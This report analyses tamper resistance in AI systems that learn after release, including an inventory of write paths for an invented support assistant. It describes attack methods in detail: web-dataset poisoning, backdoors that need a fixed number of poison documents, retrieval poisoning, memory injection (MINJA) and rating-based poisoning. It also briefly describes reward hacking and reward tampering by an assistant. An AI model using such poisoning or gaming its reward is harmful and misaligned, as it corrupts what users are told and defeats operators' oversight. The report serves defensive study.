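# Tamper resistance and adaptability in AI systems that learn continually from live data

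## How AI systems learn after release and what tampering means

An AI system that learns continually keeps changing its behaviour after release in response to new data. Examples include chatbots that keep notes on their users and consult them weeks later, and coding tools whose makers retrain them every few hours on programmers' reactions to them. Developers build such systems because prices, laws, products and people change, and a system that cannot follow these changes becomes outdated. But the new data comes from web pages, logs, ratings and stored notes that other people can edit, so whoever edits them has some influence over what the system learns. Tamper resistance in these systems means keeping that influence small for people who should not have it, while the system continues to learn.

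### Frozen systems and learning systems

A language model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Conventionally, a developer trains the model on a fixed dataset, saves a version of the weights (a checkpoint) and deploys it. Nothing users type afterwards changes those weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call a system frozen if its weights stay fixed and it carries nothing over from one exchange to the next.

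A system's internal state at a given moment, z, may include earlier messages, stored notes and the weights themselves. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), which depends on both z and x. In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the same input always produces the same distribution of answers, regardless of who asks or when. In a learning system, z changes in response to inputs, the system's own outputs and any feedback it receives. An outsider without direct access to the weights can therefore still change z by supplying inputs and feedback.

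Pacchiardi and colleagues sort learning systems into three levels, according to where the change sits:

- **In-context learning.** The system takes account of earlier turns in the same session, meaning one continuous conversation, and loses them when the session ends.
- **Storage-based learning.** The system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. The weights stay fixed.
- **Parameter-based learning.** Experience after release changes the weights, or other parts of the system's own make-up.

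A single product can combine all of these. It can also store information and change weights separately for each user or centrally for everyone, a choice that may matter as much for tampering as the level does. A false note in a shared store can mislead everyone who asks about the subject, while one in a customer's private memory misleads only that customer.

Learning within a session is the least worrying kind because it disappears when the session ends. A lie typed into a chat becomes a lasting problem only if something copies it into stored memory or a training run. In the stricter sense, continual learning therefore means using new data to change a system's behaviour after release, through its stored memory or its weights.

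### What is in use in late 2026

Storage-based learning is now ordinary consumer technology. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all carry information from one conversation into later ones, according to Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026). In June, OpenAI introduced a memory design for ChatGPT that revises old entries over time, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. Gemini builds a profile of the user from past chats. Paying users in the United States can rewrite or delete any line of the profile and see a dated history of the changes, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Coding agents, which write and run code for a user, also rely on stored information. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes instruction files that such an agent loads each session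 and folders of saved skills that it opens when they are relevant.

Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* summarises a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by 80 people. ChatGPT had created about 96% of them without an explicit request, and the researchers could trace about 84% directly to something the user had said. The sample is small, and the percentages may not apply to other products, but the security risk doesn't depend on them. If the program that reads a conversation also selects what to store, someone may be able to plant an entry through conversation alone, without editing rights.

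Model weights, however, usually stay fixed after release, according to several sources. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, describes deployed frontier models as frozen and attributes Claude's apparent recollection to a separate database it can consult. Among later sources, AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, presents the frozen checkpoint as the conventional pattern, and a preprint from November still starts from the premise that developers train a language model once and freeze it. Similarly, in medicine, Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* quotes Farhad Abtahi, of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, as saying that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and that every improvement requires retraining and fresh checks.

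The exceptions are commercial products. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company uses people's interactions with its coding model as a training signal and produces a new checkpoint every five hours. Inc. Russia reported on Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose platform automatically retrains models on feedback. Customers choose a freely downloadable model and connect the platform to their working applications. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models contract analysis and business valuation. The founders insist that people keep control of the training.

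Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their definition of continual learning because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. That distinction is less clear when a new version comes out every five hours. For tampering, it matters more whether anyone examines each batch of data and each new version before it goes live, and five hours leaves little time for a person to review them thoroughly.

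Research has gone further than the products. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data and instructions for updating its weights. In the November preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its weights without training. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for running code, and they blocked the usual training methods. The model could test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it. In the version with an extra check on reserved problems, five of the first eight sessions ended in a withdrawal and three in a submitted edit. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a result.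 Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

None of this changes what is known about deployed systems. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate across sessions, and the self-improvement results cover only mathematics in one model family. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, reported no independent replication as of 26 November. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every self-edited model before use. If the method did reach products, the graded answers would be an obvious target for tampering, since a model that diagnoses itself from false grades is likely to fix the wrong thing.

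### The learning loop

A system that retrains on live data goes round a loop of six steps.

1. **Source.** A person, program or web page produces data, such as a conversation or an edit to a wiki.
2. **Store.** The operator or the system saves it. An editable data store is any collection the system learns from that someone, or the system itself, can change: web pages, wikis, logs, ratings, memories.
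3. **Label or reward.** A user or a program attaches a judgement. The reward signal is the score, rating or inferred user reaction that training tries to increase.
4. **Training batch.** A program selects the items for the next round of training.
5. **Update.** Training adjusts the weights and saves a new checkpoint.
6. **Release.** The operator puts the new checkpoint into service, and its answers influence what people write next.

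An entry in stored memory goes straight into a later conversation, without a training batch or new weights, so it can take effect within minutes.

Suppose a company runs a support assistant that handles 20,000 conversations a day, of which customers rate 1,000. All customers share its memory store, which holds 50,000 entries with facts such as how long a refund takes. Every night the company updates the assistant's weights using the 2,000 ratings from the last two days and the conversations they belong to. This assistant has several write paths, which are routes by which a person or program can get data into a store the system learns from.

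| Step | In the invented assistant | Write paths |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 20,000 conversations a day, plus the company's help pages | Any customer, by typing; anyone who can edit a help page |
| Store | Conversation logs and 50,000 memory entries | The assistant, when it saves a note; staff with editing rights |
| Label or reward | 1,000 ratings a day | Any customer who rates; any program that can submit ratings |
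| Training batch | The last two days' 2,000 ratings | Staff and scripts that select or filter the data |
| Update | One change to the weights each night | None from outside; tampering here takes access to the company's machines |
| Release | A new checkpoint each morning | None from outside; tampering here takes permission to deploy |

Customers who rate many conversations can influence the assistant more than their share of traffic suggests. Because most customers never rate, someone who holds 20 conversations a day and rates every one accounts for 0.1% of the traffic but 2% of the ratings. Each of those ratings also counts in two successive nightly updates. A memory entry can likewise have more influence than its share of the store suggests. An entry about refunds may be one of 50,000, yet the assistant may retrieve it for every customer who asks about refunds.

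### Adaptability and integrity

This loop puts adaptability and integrity in tension. Adaptability is how quickly and fully a system follows real changes in the world or in its users' needs, as opposed to changes an attacker made up. Integrity is how little an unauthorised or dishonest source can change what the system learns.

If the company behind the invented assistant cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers will start mentioning 14 days, which contradicts the assistant's memory store. If a group of customers instead agree to claim that the period is 90 days, their reports will contradict the store too. When customer conversations are the assistant's only evidence, a rule that makes it slow to accept the false 90 days also makes it slow to accept the correct 14. Closing every write path would freeze the system, so outsiders could not corrupt it through its data, but it would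 keep quoting 30 days after the policy changed.

Tamper resistance and adaptability conflict more in some cases than in others. The company knows its own refund period, so when that changes, the system can learn the change from a help page that only two employees can edit, without relying on customers. The conflict is harder to resolve when only outsiders have the new information, such as when customers notice a fault in a new product before the company does.

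The failures have separate names because they call for different remedies. Data poisoning is deliberately adding, altering or deleting data so that a system learns something false or harmful, as the 90-day group does. Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting how people measure the system's performance, without doing what they wanted. It can happen without an attacker, as when an assistant learns to beg for five stars. Reward tampering is changing the reward record, or the process that produces it, instead of earning the reward, for example by overwriting one-star ratings in the log.

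Defenders can use validation, which checks data or an updated model before it takes effect, and rate limits, which cap how much or how fast a source or an update can change the system. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from, who changed it and which updates used it. Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint or an earlier state of a data store.

### Two neighbouring problems

Most research on continual learning has concerned a different conflict, between plasticity, the capacity to learn new things, and stability, the capacity to keep old ones. Neural networks are bad at having both, because new training overwrites the weights that held the earlier learning. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In tests that *continual learning problem* reports, a model learned facts from one set of trivia questions, and its score on another set fell by 89% when training could change all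 the weights. The drop was 71% with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights on top of a frozen model, and 11% with memory layers, which use only a few of their many parameters for any one input. Sources disagree about whether larger models forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that they suffer less interference between old and new learning, while *Transformer* mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more.

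Models can forget what they learned earlier even when no one has tampered with the data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at earlier ones still in production. The difficulty came from the volume of data and the order in which it arrived. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

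Transformer's explanation of why frozen weights are currently a good thing describes both problems. If a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, which would be a failure of integrity. With enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training, which would be a failure of stability. Solving one problem does not solve the other. For example, a model that never forgot anything would retain a planted falsehood as firmly as a fact. Mixing old data in with the new, a common remedy for forgetting, could make poisoning worse if the old data contains the poison. Small, slow updates tend to help with both problems, which is perhaps why people confuse them.

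"Tamper resistance" has another meaning in AI safety. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and retrain the model for harmful purposes, so some researchers try to build weights that make such retraining slow, expensive or useless. That attacker has the model and controls its training, whereas someone attacking the support assistant can supply only part of the data, because the company keeps the model and runs the training. Weights that resisted all change would be a great success for a published model, but in the support assistant they would also block the nightly update.

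## Finding where stored data can be corrupted

An operator can't defend a write path that nobody has noticed, so the first step is to list them all. Tracing back each item the system reads, whether to answer a customer or to train overnight, is more reliable than checking which staff have editing rights. That check will miss most write paths.

In the invented example, the support assistant reads from a memory store of 50,000 entries, so the operator asks which accounts and programs can add, change or delete an entry. One of them is a program that saves notes from conversations. Because customers write those conversations, every customer can get text into the shared memory without an editing account. The operator traces each source back until reaching a person, an outside organisation or a program that the company doesn't control.

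The list should include deletions as well as additions. If someone removes the correct entry about refunds, the assistant may instead retrieve a wrong one that used to rank below it. The list should also include copies, because correcting a help page doesn't correct a memory note that the assistant made from the old version.

The operator then answers four questions about each path.

- **Who can write?** This includes programs, and anyone who could take over an account or a web address.
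- **What does it cost them?** The price of one entry and the price of a thousand can be very different.
- **How long does the entry last?** The clock runs on the copy that the system uses, which may outlive the original.
- **Whom does it affect?** It may be one customer, everyone who asks about a subject, or everyone.

The answers need to be considered together, because a path that is cheap to use matters little if nothing written through it lasts. Research on public web data has shown that guesses about cost and duration are often badly wrong.

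### Public web pages

Most companies build on a model that another developer has already pretrained on an enormous collection of text or images, largely from the web, so they inherit whatever that collection contained. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get chosen material into such a collection. Earlier research had mostly assumed this was possible and studied the consequences.

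Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the listed address. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 750 million images, for $60. Older datasets contain more lapsed domains, but new ones have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

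The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to learn whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They served no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it misidentified a targeted picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs of real attacks in two of the datasets and found none.

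Wikipedia is exposed in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the vandalism stays in that snapshot even after they remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

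Both problems can be fixed, but each fix makes the system somewhat less adaptable. A dataset's maintainers can publish a hash of each image, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that anyone downloading it can reject an image that has changed. Six of the datasets now do this. But images also change for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash, so a strict check would have discarded most of the surviving data. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators' corrections come in. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversions caught from 50% to 90%, but the data would be a day older.

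Researchers used to express the amount of material an attacker must insert as a percentage of the dataset. This seemed reassuring, because a fixed percentage of a growing dataset is a growing amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, tested the assumption that the amount needed grows with the dataset. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which in this study made the model write gibberish.

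The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is done in practice. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

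The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset and so is closer to a nightly update. Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the success rate of attacks using a fixed number of poisoned examples barely changed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, testing a backdoor that affected how the model used software tools. The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly succeeded from about 1,000, whatever their share of the data. The thresholds differ because the models and planted behaviours differ, so neither 250 nor 750 is a safe limit for other systems. But both results are evidence against judging risk by the percentage of poisoned data. If the support assistant grew from 1,000 ratings a day to 10,000, the extra honest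 ratings might not weaken a backdoor at all.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoor would survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

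Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), and the backdoor survived entirely clean post-training that taught the models to act as agents running commands on a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model produced the planted harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the other kind. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

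That poison amounted to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the text in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still saw some success at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. Their largest model had only 4 billion weights, so the effect at frontier scale is uncertain, though the trend with size is not reassuring. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't inspect the pretraining data. It can only record this write path as one that outsiders may have used, without knowing how difficult that would have been.

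### Documents the system looks up

Many assistants look up documents while answering, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks the passages that best match the question, and the model reads them before it replies. A planted passage can affect the answer without any training, as long as the search program picks it and it sways the model more than the other passages do.

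Zou and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *PoisonedRAG*. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting such attacks, they treated writing malicious passages as an optimisation problem, with the goal of making the model give an answer chosen in advance. They tested this on three standard question sets, with and without inside knowledge of the system under attack. Planting five passages per question in collections of up to millions of texts produced the chosen answer about 90% of the time.

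Those were laboratory collections, but in 2026 a journalist got a similar result from live products without optimising anything. Thomas Germain of the BBC spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that cited a made-up championship and ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search repeated the ranking to people who asked, according to his article, which SoylentNews reposted. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that this took less than 24 hours.

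Germain's false page had no competition, since hardly anyone else can have written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such gaps in coverage data voids and explains that they leave a chatbot with little to check a claim against. But chatbots can also be fooled on subjects that many people have written about. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a brand of deodorant and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

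BGR also describes a December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, which asked ChatGPT for recommendations and examined its sources. Blogs and online lists made up about 67% of those sources. Of more than 1,000 blog posts that ChatGPT cited, nearly 80% had been updated in 2025, and recency mattered more than accuracy in getting a post included. A preference for new pages helps an assistant adapt, for example by noticing that a price has changed, but it threatens integrity because it also favours whoever published most recently.

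A website's good reputation does not make everything on it reliable. Antipov (2026) reports research in which AI search gave more weight to ordinary users' text than to vetted sources (*Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*). An inventory that lists a discussion site as one source with one level of trust therefore doesn't show that thousands of people can write there.

Most of this evidence comes from single demonstrations, which prove that the data could be corrupted this way at the time but give little indication of how often it works. The companies have also been responding. Google's spam policy now prohibits manipulating AI answers, according to India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*. Some chatbots have begun to add warnings or skip doubtful sites.

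The support assistant looks up only the company's help pages and its own memory, so it avoids most of this risk. If someone switched on web search so that it could find manufacturers' manuals, any blogger who wrote about those products could also put text into what it reads. A blog page would normally stop influencing the assistant once it went offline or dropped out of the search results, unless the assistant had saved what it read.

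### Stored memories

MINJA (memory injection attack), which Dong, Xu and colleagues described in 2025, is the best-known demonstration that conversation alone can corrupt a stored memory. The agents they attacked saved past questions with the reasoning behind each answer, and reused the records most similar to a new question as examples. All users shared the store, but the attacker had no direct access to it and could only ask questions. Those questions led the agent to save a record with a false reasoning step, such as one that swapped one patient's data for another's. When another user later asked about that patient, the agent retrieved the bad record and followed it.

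Dong and colleagues found that the malicious record got into memory over 95% of the time and, in most tests, then produced the intended wrong answer over 70% of the time. An operator judging a claim about memory attacks should consider these rates separately, because a harmful entry has no effect until a question retrieves it, which may happen weeks later or never.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, a study from January 2026, calls the conditions behind those rates idealised. The study tested attacks on an agent that answers questions about health records, varying the memory's initial contents, the number of attacking prompts and the number of records retrieved at a time. The attack was much less effective when the memory already contained genuine records, probably because the agent could then draw on correct examples of similar questions. The study covered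 only one kind of agent and small models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it gives reason to doubt the headline rates but doesn't establish rates for other systems.

The support assistant's 50,000 entries protect it less than their number suggests, because a false entry competes only with entries about the same subject. Suppose the store has 40 notes about refunds and none about a kettle that went on sale this morning. If an attacker adds a false note about each, the refund note has to outrank 40 others, but the kettle note is the only one the assistant will find. The operator should therefore estimate how hard an attack would be for each subject, and expect it to be easiest on the subjects the assistant most needs to learn about.

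MINJA works because one user's questions shape the examples another user gets, so giving each customer a private memory would largely defeat it. But the assistant could then no longer use what it learned from one customer to help another. If one customer reported a faulty kettle, for example, it couldn't warn others about the fault.

### Streams of new training data

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual warning about learning from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it did not describe. How much Tay learned is disputed. Many of the worst posts came from users telling it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. But it also produced some offensive replies without being told to repeat anything. An inventory would list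 these two kinds of post separately, because a chatbot can use an insult it has learned on other users, whereas one it merely repeats is over after one message.

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence, although most use small image classifiers instead of chatbots. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025), a model learns a series of tasks, each with new kinds of image to recognise, and never sees the data from earlier tasks again. The attacker controls the data for a single task, knows nothing about the others and has no access to the model.

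The researchers used a crude attack, damaging images in ordinary ways, such as blurring, and leaving the labels correct. It did the most harm across the sequence of tasks when they damaged only some of the classes in the poisoned task. The model could then tell the classes apart by the blur without learning as much about what the objects looked like. The table gives final accuracy in one such experiment, with five tasks of two classes each and the third task poisoned. The learning method, LwF, is designed to preserve the model's old answers while it learns new ones. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on all the tasks at once.

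| Final accuracy on | One task at a time, clean | One task at a time, poisoned | All tasks at once, clean | All tasks at once, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks before the poisoned one | 62.3% | 43.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| The poisoned task | 50.2% | 41.9% | 93.6% | 46.2% |
| Tasks after the poisoned one | 63.9% | 50.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the model trained on everything at once. But when it learned one task at a time, accuracy also fell by 18.5 percentage points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones, though the attacker had tampered with neither. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. With another technique, EWC, on a dataset with 100 classes instead of 10, poisoning lowered overall accuracy by only one to three points, but that model's accuracy was just 33.9% even on clean data.

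Making a model hold on harder to its old knowledge can shift much of the damage from later tasks to earlier ones. When Pawlak and colleagues strengthened the part of LwF that resists change, damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. They point out that only a model that has stopped learning altogether is immune.

For this attack to work, the attacker must spoil nearly all the examples in the affected classes. Spoiling 80% had far less effect than spoiling 100%. A tiny share was enough in the backdoor studies because a backdoor teaches a response to a trigger that clean data almost never contains, so clean data does little to contradict it. An attack meant to cause general damage has to outweigh clean examples of the same subject. An operator probably needs to watch the number of suspicious examples to catch backdoors, and their share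 of each subject to catch general damage.

In the support assistant, one person is unlikely to supply most of a batch of 2,000 ratings. But on the new kettle's first day there may be only 12 ratings about it, and one person could supply ten of them.

Developers normally check a model's accuracy on a reserved part of the new data, but here that part carried the same blur, so the model appeared to do well and the attack went unnoticed. The proposed detector measures how much training on a task changes the model's internal activity from layer to layer, and compares that with the change caused by an early task the operator assumes is clean. If the new change is too large, the system returns to its earlier weights and skips the task. At the simplest threshold, the detector caught 80% of attacks that damaged every class in a task and 60% of those that damaged half of them. It also rejected about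 2% of clean tasks. A system with nightly updates would therefore lose about eight good ones a year. That seems bearable, but the detector seems to miss too many of the more harmful half-class attacks, at 40%.

Storing 2,000 clean examples from across the model's tasks and training on them alongside the new data was much simpler and worked better in these tests, and with it poisoning no longer hurt the other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues call this protection unrealistic because, in their set-up, the attacker poisons only one task and the stored examples are clean by definition. In practice, somebody has to keep those examples clean, and the place they are stored has its own write paths.

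Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, give another reason not to rely too heavily on stored examples. They ran about 4,500 simulations on small image datasets with three learning methods, including some that replay old examples, to test whether an attacker could stop a model from learning something it had not yet been trained on. Their simplest attack labelled one round's pictures as a class due in a later round. When the real class arrived, the model recognised it less well, by up to 62% on handwritten digits and up to 40% on colour photographs. Unlike Pawlak's attacker, this one knew what was coming.

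Subtler versions worked less reliably. Some made slight changes to the pictures in one round to spoil the next. One of these left one method roughly unaffected and improved another's accuracy on the next round in five cases out of eight. A second version reduced learning by up to 10% in some rounds and increased it in others. Both needed access to the model or a good copy of it. Kluss and Bunzel say nobody had studied attacks on learning new material before they did, although Pawlak and colleagues had already measured damage to later tasks.

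Neither paper tested a language model, and a support assistant doesn't learn in separate rounds of new classes. But advance knowledge would probably still help attackers. If the company announces the kettle a month before it goes on sale, it also tells attackers what the assistant is about to learn, at a time when there is no honest feedback to contradict them.

### The inventory for the support assistant

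The inventory below assumes that the company built its hypothetical assistant on another developer's model. Two of the durations it lists are easy to underestimate. A rating leaves the training batch after two nights, but its effect stays in the weights until later training gradually removes it or someone restores an earlier checkpoint. A help page may be wrong for only an hour, but the assistant may save a note from it during that hour and keep using the note after the page is corrected.

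The path from conversation to memory note deserves attention first. Any customer can use it to plant a false note in minutes, and the note lasts indefinitely and reaches everyone who asks about its subject. False ratings also reach everyone, but it usually takes many of them to change the model's weights. An attacker could do more damage through staff accounts than by either of these routes, but would have to break in or find a dishonest employee. The company can't close the path through the base model and can only choose its supplier carefully.

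| Write path | Who can write | Cost to an attacker | How long it lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation that the assistant saves as a memory note | Any customer | Minutes of typing; least for subjects with few other notes | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Everyone who asks about the subject |
| Conversation with a rating | Any customer who rates | One conversation and one click, many times over | Two nightly updates, then in the weights | Potentially everyone |
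| Conversation without a rating | Any customer | Minutes of typing | As long as the company keeps its logs | Nobody, unless the assistant saves a note or staff later train on the logs |
| Ratings that a program submits | Any program with access to the rating system | Almost nothing per rating, once it has access | Two nightly updates, then in the weights | Potentially everyone |
| Edit to a help page | Staff with editing rights, or anyone using their accounts | A stolen password or a dishonest employee | Until someone corrects the page and every note made from it | Everyone who asks about the subject |
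| Direct edit or deletion in the memory store | Staff with editing rights, or anyone using their accounts | A stolen password or a dishonest employee | Until someone notices and restores the entry | Everyone who asks about the subject |
| Change to the scripts that select or filter training data | Engineers, or anyone using their accounts | Access to the company's code | Every night until someone fixes the script, then in the weights | Potentially everyone |
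| Pretraining data of the base model | Anyone who can edit a page, or buy a lapsed domain, that the developer collects | From nothing to tens of dollars for access; the number of documents needed is uncertain | Possibly until the company changes its base model | Everyone, or only those whose messages contain a trigger |

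## Finding where feedback and reward signals can be corrupted

Customer ratings are harder to check than a memory note about refunds, which a company can compare with its refund policy. A rating is often the only evidence of what the customer thought. If the invented support assistant's average rating rises from 4.1 stars to 4.5 in a week, the nightly updates may have made customers happier. It's also possible that people submitted false ratings, that the assistant learned to avoid situations in which customers leave bad ones, or that a program changed the ratings in the log.

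The average rating looks the same in every case, so the operator needs other evidence to tell the cases apart. The remedies also differ. Capping the number of ratings from each account can limit false ratings, but it doesn't stop an assistant from putting off unhappy customers before they reach the rating button.

### People who give false ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest customer can plant a falsehood in a model by sending it messages and giving its answers a thumbs up or down. The attacker can't write the model's answers, see its training data or reach the developer's machines. Because the model won't normally write the falsehood, the attacker words a message so that it sometimes gives the false answer and sometimes the true one, then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. After training on those ratings, the model also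 favours the false answer when other people ask ordinary questions.

The researchers tested this on two open models with about 7 billion weights each, and their main results come from one of them, Zephyr-7B. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers. After training, the model answered multiple-choice questions that offered a true and a false statement, and open questions in its own words. To find the most damage ratings could do, the researchers also ran a version in which the attacker had privileged access and put positively rated false answers straight into the training data.

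| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Model picks the false or insecure option | Model produces it in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Training data | 97% (5% before the attack) | 93% |
| Facts about an invented animal | Messages and ratings only | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | Messages and ratings only | 80.7% (34% before) | No clear effect |
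| Insecure programming habit | Messages and ratings only | 53% | 60% |

The result for the invented animal was 65% when the attacker's messages included the question that other users would later ask, and 51% when they didn't. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, barely moved, going from 63.2% to 62.9% with privileged access and staying around 60% without it. An operator who checks only that a new checkpoint does as well as the old one on general tests would therefore miss the attack.

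Adding honest ratings didn't help much either. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and when the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. This fits what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

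The last column of the table matters most for a system that talks to customers, and its results are much less alarming. The model rarely repeated the planted facts in its own words, even when the researchers raised the training set to 5,000 items and the poisoned share to 40%. With 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, it did so 16% of the time. The insecure code was different, probably because the model already had that habit and the ratings only had to make it more common. If that explanation is right, an attacker would find it easier to make the support assistant more generous with refunds than to make it quote a refund period that doesn't exist.

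These experiments don't show that the attack works on a commercial product. Hillel and colleagues simulated the attacker's logs and used every rating for training, whereas a company may filter its ratings first. They got GPT-5, a much stronger model, to give the false answer in about 43% of attempts, but they couldn't train it on the resulting ratings. They also repeated the test with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, and got 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but it is much weaker.

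The support assistant also trains on batches of 2,000 ratings collected over two days, so an attacker would need 200 false ratings, or 100 a day, to make up 10% of a batch. One account that submitted 100 in a day would stand out, but 50 accounts with two ratings each might not. The attacker could also continue submitting false ratings so that every nightly update included some.

The company can counter false ratings by limiting whose ratings count and what the assistant learns from them. Caps per account make it harder for one person to supply 100 ratings. The company could also exclude ratings on answers that merely repeat something in the customer's message, since the attack depends on the attacker supplying the false answer. This would discard some honest ratings, because customers sometimes quote a policy and ask whether it still applies. The assistant doesn't need to learn the refund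 period from ratings when a help page states it. Ratings are more useful for things only customers can judge, such as whether an explanation was clear.

An attacker with access to the stored ratings could corrupt them without holding any conversations. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can swap labels in a dataset but can't add anything to it. Each item is a pair of answers with a label for the one a person preferred, as DPO requires. The analysis covers a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, swapping a given label changes the training gradient by the same amount whatever the current weights are. The attacker therefore needs to find a few swaps whose effects on the gradient add up to the change they want.

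This also makes it possible to prove that some attacks can't succeed. Let G be the size of the total push the attacker needs, B the largest push from any single swap, and μ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the two most similar pushes line up. No attack with K swaps can produce the exact change if

G² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1)).

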